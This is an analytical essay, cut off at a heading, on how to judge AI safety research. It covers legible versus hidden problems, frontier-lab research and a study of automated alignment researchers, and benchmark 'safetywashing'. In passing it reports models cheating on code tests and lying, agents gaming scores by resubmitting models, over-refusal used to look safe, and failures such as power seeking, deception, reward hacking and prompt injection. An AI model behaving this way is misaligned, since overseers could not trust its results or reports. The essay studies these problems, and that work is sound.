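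A problem is "legible" in Dai's sense if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. A chatbot that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon is an obvious example. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while they can see that an important safety problem remains unsolved.
2. They can't see or understand some other dangerous problems, so those problems won't delay release.
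3. Solving a visible problem therefore brings release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.
4. Releasing a very capable system with the hidden problems unsolved could be catastrophic.
5. So solving highly visible problems has little value, or even does harm, while making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that leaders will wait. One reader doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought competition would push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument could be restated to cover only problems that are likely to delay release.

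The restated argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower. If a company would release a model whether or not it flattered users, fixing the flattery can't bring the release forward. The doubt about leaders also counts against the work Dai favours, because there is little point in showing leaders a hidden problem if they ignore the ones they can already see.

A more general objection was that "good things are good", and that people should be suspicious of any argument against fixing a real fault. Dai answered that someone building more capable AI could say the same, since nearly everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe. Wentworth reached a conclusion similar to Dai's, but he worried less about false confidence than about progress on visible problems making hidden ones worse. His main example was RLHF.

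Dai also discusses a counterargument from Christiano, who had defended work on RLHF. The counterargument is that solving a hidden problem, such as supervising systems cleverer than people, may require solving a visible one first, such as getting current models to do what people want. Dai would dispute the details of that dependency and how promising existing supervision methods are, and also asks whether even less visible problems deserve the effort more. Another reader observed that much practical safety research already deals with faults that executives don't yet recognise. If so, Dai's criticism applies to far less of the field than it first seems to.

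### Disagreement about the hardest part

Dai was reluctant to give examples of hidden problems, because readers who couldn't see why one mattered would dismiss it. Dai's later list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes concentration of power in an economy run by advanced AI, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

Soares would put the hardest part elsewhere. He thinks aiming an AI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it, and that people can leave most moral questions until the immediate danger has passed. Dai thinks MIRI concentrates too much on a takeover by a misaligned AI. If someone solved that problem, the public would no longer find MIRI's case for holding back convincing, but the philosophical and political problems would remain. Soares would therefore see a method that reliably aimed a superhuman system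 at a chosen goal as a major success, while Dai might see it as a danger. Davidad's list of 13 core problems gives a funder still more candidates for the hardest part.

### Little to learn from

Nobody can run Soares's test on a real superhuman system, so the answer depends on a forecast. Evidence from current models barely affects his forecast. He predicted in 2022 that models would do better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. Asked whether his view could be falsified, he said that a real theory of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he couldn't specify those levels beforehand, and he conceded that sceptics would probably stay unconvinced until it was too late.

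Models have since become much more capable. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one of the people Soares had criticised, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. His colleague Jan Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls worrying signs in early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on tests of its code and OpenAI's o3 lying a lot. He still thinks the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Someone who shares Soares's fears can reply that companies keep training away whatever misbehaviour they can observe, so their models would come to look aligned whether or not they were.

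The test also doesn't help much in choosing among the many projects that fail it. A donor with applications from ten groups that evaluate models for dangerous abilities would learn only that none of them solves the core problem, which the groups would probably admit. The test could be right to reject nearly everything, but the donor would then need another way to choose among the groups, or a reason to fund something else.

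### From research to a halt

Many people who hold this view now put their hopes in stopping AI development. In 2022 Soares included political agreement among the plans that avoided the hard part. He supported attempts to reach agreement, but didn't believe governments could manage it or tell real solutions from false ones. MIRI's later turn to advocacy makes sense if almost no research passes the test and time is short. A halt wouldn't align any AI system, so it fails the test too, but it would give people more time to find something that passes.

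A reply in the discussion of legible problems, apparently by Dai, also concludes that humanity shouldn't attempt the transition to advanced AI now. It recommends stopping first, because stopping changes the world less and so has fewer unforeseen consequences. People could then search patiently for considerations they have missed, and resume only when they seem to have found the most important ones.

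Ryan Greenblatt, whom Soares had cast as the defender of ELK, thinks the danger depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. That is still an enormous risk, but if he is right, much of the research that fails Soares's test is worth doing.

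## The view that useful work needs frontier models and the companies that build them

Much of the research that fails Soares's test is what another group most wants to fund. They judge a project by whether its researchers learn from real AI systems and whether its results reach the people who deploy those systems. They rate finding a fault in a widely used model and getting the developer to fix it highly, and rate proving a theorem about idealised agents poorly, however deep the theorem.

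Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was the first full statement of this view. It combines three claims: that serious problems show up in capable models and nobody can foresee them all in the abstract, that developers adopt a safety method only if it works at full scale and at a tolerable cost, and that someone cautious should be at the frontier. These claims are easy to conflate, but a researcher could accept the first two and still wish Anthropic had never been founded.

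### Learning from real systems

Anthropic argued that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with the thing they study, and gave an example from AI's history. Researchers long worried on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck during training and fail to learn, but this worry was mistaken. They failed to anticipate a real problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that fool a network.

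Anthropic acknowledged that this argument supports doing experiments, but not necessarily on the largest models. It gave other reasons for using those models. Some of the worst failures may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some methods, such as debate, don't work on weak models, and researchers need to see how any method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models too. Anthropic added that customer access isn't enough, because interpretability and training experiments require the model itself.

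This last point is weaker than it was in 2023, because the best downloadable models now trail the closed ones by months rather than years. But outsiders still can't find a frontier model's faults before its release unless the company gives them access.

### Getting methods into use

A safeguard protects people only if developers install it, and developers tend to reject methods that make a model expensive or unhelpful. People inside a company find out early which methods have that problem. Anthropic wanted to build an organisation that could quickly put new safety research into real systems. Part of its defence of RLHF was the hope that developers would invest more in safety once they saw that safety work made models more valuable.

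In his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak asked why other companies would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. Other companies did adopt RLHF, but it also made chatbots easier to sell. A method that reduces risk without helping sales would be a much better test of whether companies adopt good research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in November 2025 shows the appeal of working at a company that builds frontier models. After nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team investigating how much was at stake in advanced AI, he left to help write Claude's constitution, so his work could affect a model that people use. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) also gives the best argument against taking the job. Most of the existential risk from misalignment may come from AI systems that disobey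 such documents. A rule against taking over the world is easy to write, and improving the document does little to make an AI system obey it. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this argument but still thought the work was worth trying.

### A cautious company at the frontier

Anthropic said that safety research that needs frontier models might speed up a dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

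Carlsmith makes the more careful case that a frontier company is unusually well placed to set standards for dangerous-capability tests, publish alignment research on the best models, reveal alarming behaviour and support regulation. He thinks the good Anthropic can do this way outweighs what it adds to the race, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He also notes that the comparison depends on what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which makes it much harder to be confident of the answer.

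He concedes much to the other side. He sees a double-digit chance that the technology destroys humanity's future, and he thinks Anthropic itself might be the cause. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try with today's knowledge. He thinks the only good reason to try is that someone else may do it anyway. The case for a cautious company at the frontier therefore depends as much on a forecast of what its rivals will do as on its own caution.

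Carlsmith also worries about the effects of taking the job. He can write freely about AI as long as he speaks only for himself, but he needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there. He may come to agree with his colleagues for bad reasons, and his shares would lose value if he pushed for something that hurt the business. He agrees that the concentration of safety researchers at one company is a problem, and he adds to it by joining. Outsiders may read his choice as an endorsement, which is partly why he published the essay.

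### An experiment with automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published their study of AI agents that do alignment research, which is some of the best recent evidence for learning by experiment. They have since changed its title from a claim that such agents can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures to the more modest *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents worked on ten failures:

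| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
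| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed published methods. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model. The agents shared their results and tried again. They weren't allowed to use test questions or copy a stronger model's answers, and a monitoring model checked their code for violations.

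The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. If *b* is the model's score before training and *s* its score afterwards, that share is (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), so a model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such shares. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving the model on one test and ignoring the others.

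Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted when another AI system questioned the model over several turns.

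Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, each with at least a year's experience and a paper on a relevant failure, to propose methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and jailbreaks. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

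According to the study, this is not a direct comparison. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck. Frontier-company researchers with more time might also have done better. Anthropic's summary of the deception results compares the agents' 85% with a human average of 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

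The comparison was unfair because the human specialists couldn't test their ideas, but it shows that specialists often fail without testing, even on well-studied problems. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the safety score and passed a check that the model hadn't lost general ability. Trial and error was also cheap, not counting the chips used for training. At the study's rates, five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, while one human idea cost up to $1,200.

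The study gives less support to the claim about adoption. Anthropic says the agents' fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The fixes passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A company might well refuse to ship a model whose instruction-following had worsened that much.

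In one experiment closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agents were optimising their score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

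That was also the only experiment that needed an unreleased frontier model. The others used downloadable models and an AI agent that cost about $4 an hour, and Anthropic has published the code. Someone who had never worked at a frontier company could repeat most of the experiments, so the study is much better evidence for doing experiments than for joining Anthropic.

### Failures that nobody has a test for

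Critics worry that fixing visible failures will hide deeper ones. Chen and colleagues found a small example of this. When they scored agents on a single prompt-injection test, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but it closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection test and made the model worse on a third. In a separate experiment on a larger model, 69 of 73 rejected attempts had failed a check for refusing harmless requests, which is the easiest way for a model to look safe.

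Using several tests helps, but only with failures that people already know how to measure. According to the study, failures that emerge only over days of work would be much slower to investigate. The study didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but a system trying hard to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

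An earlier Anthropic project came a little closer to the central problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents could still measure their results on that task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider alignment questions that people have to settle by judgement. They argue that even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it, automated research could contain serious errors that nobody notices, which would leave developers confident in a dangerous model. According to a summary from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, this could be worse than with human researchers because optimisation favours the mistakes that reviewers miss, and AI systems built in similar ways may all make the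 same ones.

People who favour experiments can reasonably cite *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which points out that automated researchers could test and improve the methods people would use to supervise them, such as ways of detecting a scheming model. Progress on measurable problems might then make the others easier to measure. Nobody has shown that this works for systems much more capable than people, and the August study doesn't test it.

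### When "being at the table" justifies anything

The argument for a cautious company can justify almost any capabilities work. Its researchers need frontier models, so it has to build them. Building them takes money, so it needs products that compete with its rivals', and a better model makes the next round of safety research more relevant. Each step sounds reasonable, but the argument gives no point at which the company should stop. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another forum post, claims that Anthropic gave early staff and investors the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier, then pushed it anyway, and advises people to treat it as a normal frontier company.

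Matuschak's other complaint about the 2023 document was that it never discussed the incentives of founders, funders and staff, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. Carlsmith does discuss them, and he distrusts any argument for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing even if that would cripple its business.

He also suggests limiting the argument by asking whether a particular person's work there does good. By default, he says, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company needs a specific reason to think their own job is an exception. Someone whose job is to try to break Claude's safeguards may have such a reason, but it doesn't apply to a colleague who makes training cheaper.

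### What would make someone leave

Someone who believes in learning from evidence ought to be able to say what evidence would make them quit. Carlsmith says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing publicly as he wants to. He would also leave if he decided that joining had been a mistake, though he thinks he is more likely to find something better to do. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but the essay doesn't name a specific sign that would show when that time has come.

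Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has been more specific about when he would stop if he ran an AI company. In an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's essay, he stressed that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic and said he would stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act. He wouldn't commit to stopping at any particular level of capability.

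In 2023, Anthropic said that if its safety techniques failed, it would try to convince the world of the danger and help build the case for a halt. But it warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. If so, Karnofsky's concrete signs might appear too late or never.

An employee could watch the company's conduct as well as its models. If the claim about adoption is right, a frontier company should use an effective safety method once someone inside has shown it works at a tolerable cost. If the company repeatedly failed to use such methods, the employee would have a good reason to leave, even if the models still seemed well behaved.

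## The view that safety gains must be measured against capability gains

A company might train a stronger model, add a new safety method, and announce that the model lies less often than its predecessor. That could be true even if the method did nothing, because the stronger model might have lied less anyway. People who hold the third view of safety work want to use measurements to rule out that possibility. They credit a project only for differential progress, the part of a safety gain that the general rise in capability wouldn't have produced on its own.

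### Safer than by default

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika started from the premise that more intelligence can make a model either safer or more dangerous, a point *Safetywashing* later repeated. A knowledgeable, quick-witted person isn't necessarily honest or kind, and they saw no reason to expect a machine to be different. So if a method raises both a model's capability and its safety score, the method's overall effect on risk is unclear.

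They illustrate this with a researcher who wants to improve on model A. Model B is safer than A but no more capable, while model C is both safer and more capable. B is the clearer gain because C's extra intelligence might help or harm. They call that extra intelligence a "capabilities externality", another term for capability spillover.

Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point on a capability test has come with two extra points on an honesty test. A new training method raises capability by 3 points and honesty by 10. The capability gain would ordinarily come with 6 points of honesty, so the method gets credit for the other 4. If honesty had risen by only 5 points, the method would have done worse than ordinary progress, although its inventors could still truthfully say that their model had become more honest.

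Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report how their work affects both a safety measure and a measure that tracks general capability. Their example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike anything a model was trained on. Models that recognise ordinary images more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. Some methods still pass the test because they improve detection by more than the gain in accuracy would predict.

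They also answered people who say that safety researchers must build more capable systems in order to study them. They thought that plenty of neglected safety problems needed no such systems, and that safety researchers could let everyone else advance capabilities and then use the results. But if researchers wait for a company to build a system, the company may then refuse them the access they need to study it.

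### From a principle to a correlation

Hendrycks and Mazeika were also among the authors of *Safetywashing*, which Ren and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. The paper applies the idea to safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. If more capable models nearly always score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer can raise the score simply by training a bigger model. The method has five steps:

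1. Run many models on many capability benchmarks, and put the results in a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense, among other things.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that hard and easy benchmarks are on the same scale.
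3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. For chat models, this one combination explains 70.8% of the variance in the results.
4. Give each model a capability score by projecting its row onto that component. In practice, this means multiplying each standardised result by the benchmark's weight and adding up.
5. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are exactly reversed.

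Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests. Higher is safer on both safety tests.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Moral knowledge | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 81 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.35 | 52 | 74 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 0.35 | 58 | 69 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 0.00 | 61 | 52 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 77 | 60 |

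The maths results have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and the knowledge results have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Model C's standardised results are therefore 0 and 0.5, while D's are 0.5 and −0.5. When there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, the first principal component gives each a weight of about 0.71, so C scores 0.71 × (0 + 0.5) = 0.35 and D scores 0. Both models have 115 points in total, but C ranks higher because models differ less on the knowledge test, so a 10-point lead on that test adds more to the score.

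The order by capability is E, C, D, B, A, and the order by moral knowledge is E, D, C, B, A. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the Spearman correlation (with no ties) is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Only C and D have swapped places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The order by resistance to flattery is A, B, C, E, D, so Σ*d*² with capability is 34 and the correlation is −0.7.

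The company that makes model E could advertise E's moral knowledge as a safety achievement, but a buyer can learn little from the score except that E is a capable model. On the flattery test, models seem to do worse as they become more capable, but five models are far too few to be sure. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about 23% of the time.

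### What the real models showed

Ren and colleagues write their correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
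| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids common American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists known tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
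| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" gives, as an example of a high correlation, the 81.5% correlation between scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Its capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and it calls anything below 40% low. By these standards, around half of the safety benchmarks it examined mostly measured capability.

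The pattern would have been hard to guess. Some people had argued that a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks, so more capable models would become robust anyway. Others had argued that every intelligent system has blind spots, as optical illusions show in humans. Both arguments sound reasonable, and each fits some of the benchmarks. Robustness rose with capability (81.5%) on ANLI, an older set of language questions that people wrote to fool models, but not on jailbreaks.

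Bias benchmarks also varied in how their scores correlated with capability. Half of the BBQ benchmark leaves out the information needed to answer its questions, to test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. Scores on this half had a correlation of −37.3% with capability. The other half supplies the information, and scores on it had a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ's creators included the second half only as a comparison, and Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result.

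They think such mislabelling has several causes, none of which requires anyone to lie. Companies want to look responsible, academics know that the word "safety" helps with some grant applications, and people tend to accept whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety research.

### Two ways to measure calibration

The clearest case in the paper is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Researchers commonly score calibration with the Brier score or root mean square (RMS) calibration error, and lower is better on both. Across chat models answering MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

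The arithmetic explains why. Suppose a model is always *c* confident in its answers and is right a fraction *p* of the time. In this simple case, its RMS calibration error is the gap between *c* and *p*. Its Brier score is the average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, which works out as:

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term measures calibration. The second depends only on accuracy and, once accuracy is above 50%, shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better (lower) Brier score of 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. RMS calibration error ranks the two correctly, at 0 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

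The Brier score is safe to use for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, provided that neither method changes how often the model is right. It is misleading for comparing different models, as leaderboards do. So whether calibration counts as a safety problem or a capability problem depends on how people measure it.

### GPQA's change of use

GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that are hard to answer even with Google, began as a tool for safety research. The GPQA paper says the questions' difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", which study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In such an experiment, a non-expert might have to decide whether to believe a model's answer, and the experimenter, who knows the correct answer, could see whether the supervision had worked.

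GPQA was made for oversight research, where the result that matters for safety is how often the non-expert ends up with the right answer. Most people who use GPQA report the simpler figure of how often the model itself is right, which measures scientific knowledge. By July 2026, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) had combined GPQA with MMLU as its measure of capability and checked safety benchmarks against it.

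Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods from oversight research are repackaged ways of making models better at answering questions. This criticism seems fair when a method's only evidence is a higher GPQA score, but it is unfair to an experiment that holds the model fixed and shows that people catch more of its mistakes. GPQA is still a good benchmark for such experiments.

### What a low correlation doesn't prove

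A benchmark that scored models by rolling dice would have almost no correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation does not indicate a benchmark's quality, but they also advise researchers to design benchmarks with low correlations, and anyone who follows that advice carelessly could produce a useless test.

Wang and colleagues, a group of independent researchers, found that the correlation between R-Judge scores and capability depends on how the benchmark is scored. In R-Judge, models read records of what AI agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. The researchers tested models released in 2024 and 2025. When they gave equal weight to accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU, a capability benchmark, was 0.71. When they scored only the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly, the correlation fell to 0.16, but a model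 could get a perfect score on that measure by calling every record safe. R-Judge's usual score has the opposite flaw, because a program that calls every record unsafe gets 0.69 and beats five of the 21 models.

A weak model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks, and a failed attempt counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B scored safest on AgentHarm, though it is a small model and was among the weakest at science questions. Its score doesn't show whether it refused to do things like commit fraud or tried and failed.

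The reverse can also happen. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 to be more dangerous than GPT-2 because GPT-2 isn't capable of designing a weapon. On this reasoning, the −87.5% for biological weapons knowledge was nearly inevitable, since a model that knows more biology will also know more of the dangerous parts. The figure still shows that making models bigger won't solve this problem.

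### Which models, and which methods

A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues used only downloadable models from 2024 or earlier, and eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of one model, Qwen-1.5. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the work on LessWrong, where a reader objected that newer models tend to be more capable and have also had more safety training. If so, a high correlation might reflect the history of safety work rather than show that the work was unnecessary. The reader added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had already had special safety treatment.

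adamk agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic link between capability and safety and might not hold for later models. He thought the method made most sense within one class of models, or even one family. Wang and colleagues later compared models from the same developer, and the results support his caution. Within six organisations, the correlations between capability and safety differed in sign and averaged close to zero (−0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks). Equally capable models from different organisations differed in safety, which is what one would expect if developers' choices matter, though the study can't show the cause.

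Testing too few models also makes these correlations unreliable. The 0.16 for R-Judge was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. They also found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they had tested 18.

For judging a single project, a before-and-after comparison on one model is much better evidence than a benchmark's correlation with capability across models, even if that correlation is stable. Suppose researchers train a model to stop repeating misconceptions, its TruthfulQA score rises by 15 points, and its results on every capability test stay the same. That is differential progress by Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition, although TruthfulQA has an 81.2% correlation with capability. The August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers checked whether a fix reduced the model's capability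 but not whether it increased it, so a fix that worked by making the model more capable would have passed.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can control for capability by holding the model fixed, but they recommend new benchmarks because they don't expect people to keep doing so. They say that image recognition researchers once used robustness measures that adjusted for capability, then gradually stopped. Developers who want good publicity also have an incentive to compare this year's model with last year's.

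### Newer models and newer tests

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large replication. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them meant to measure safety, and dropped eight benchmarks with unusable results. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held in separate analyses of models released before and after October 2024, so the earlier result wasn't peculiar to old models.

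The same paper also examined BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one question, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The paper found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

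Another of their findings complicates Ren and colleagues' account. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if both used a language model as the judge, and whether they were meant to measure the same thing made no clear difference. Many of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found to track capability have fixed right answers, while jailbreak tests usually need a judge, so the scoring method may explain some of the difference in how closely they track capability. It can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench uses a language model as the judge and still has a 78.7% correlation with capability.

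Some newer benchmarks are designed to avoid this problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy, whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty, whether it says what it believes when under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. MASK is one of six tests in a risk index published by the Center for AI Safety, along with MACHIAVELLI and a measure of overconfidence on difficult academic questions, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. Many of the people who wrote *Safetywashing* worked at the center, and they seem to be following the paper's advice here.

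*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents turn to dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. But it measured capability with a ranking of chatbots based on whose answers people prefer. Ren and colleagues had treated an earlier version of the same ranking as an alignment benchmark, and complained that it mostly measured capability. Both uses are defensible, which shows how little agreement there is on how to distinguish alignment from capability.

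*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, covers more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its safety and general capability scores had a correlation of −0.35, but with only nine models, that is hard to distinguish from no correlation. Its capability score also depends mostly on competition mathematics.

### Problems that might solve themselves

People who accept the measurements can still disagree about which problems to work on. adamk and colleagues argue that safety researchers should leave problems that correlate highly with capabilities to everyone else, because those problems will shrink as models improve. Safety researchers should instead work on problems that will remain, they argue, such as sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The argument is strongest if AI systems soon take over AI research, since safety researchers may then have little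 time and computing power, and would waste them by making models more capable.

But a property can improve with capability and still not improve fast enough. Suppose a model that runs part of a hospital makes a dangerous error once in a thousand decisions, and its successor makes one in two thousand. If the hospital gives the successor ten times as many decisions, patients face five times as many dangerous errors. Research that cut the error rate further would be worthwhile even if next year's model would have reached the same rate without it, because patients would be safer in the meantime.

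Trends among today's models may also not hold for later ones. adamk and colleagues say that truthfulness seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models than it is now, and they thought it reasonable to predict the same change for sycophancy. The change could equally go the other way. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, a high correlation gives the false reassurance he warned about, and dropping alignment research because of it would be a serious mistake. Ren and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that if dangerous edge cases will persist in stronger models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them, which is a reason to build better benchmarks.

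The view also offers little guidance on work that doesn't produce a score. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research and the detection of hidden backdoors in models because neither had well-established benchmarks. AI control mostly changes the safeguards around a model rather than the model itself, so the model's benchmark scores wouldn't reflect most of the benefit. A funder who insisted on measured differential progress would also have to turn down nearly all theory and governance research, including work on a chip that could verify compliance with a treaty.

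## The view that funding and power decide what safety work is for

People who hold the fourth view judge a project by who pays for it, who gains from it, and which options it leaves out, such as not building the system. They would ask who chose what a safety benchmark measures before asking how well a model scores on it. Otherwise they have little in common. Some are scholars who want much stricter regulation of AI companies, some are activists who want the companies to stop, and some are conservatives and investors who think fear of AI will lead to too much regulation.

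### Scholars of ethics and of science

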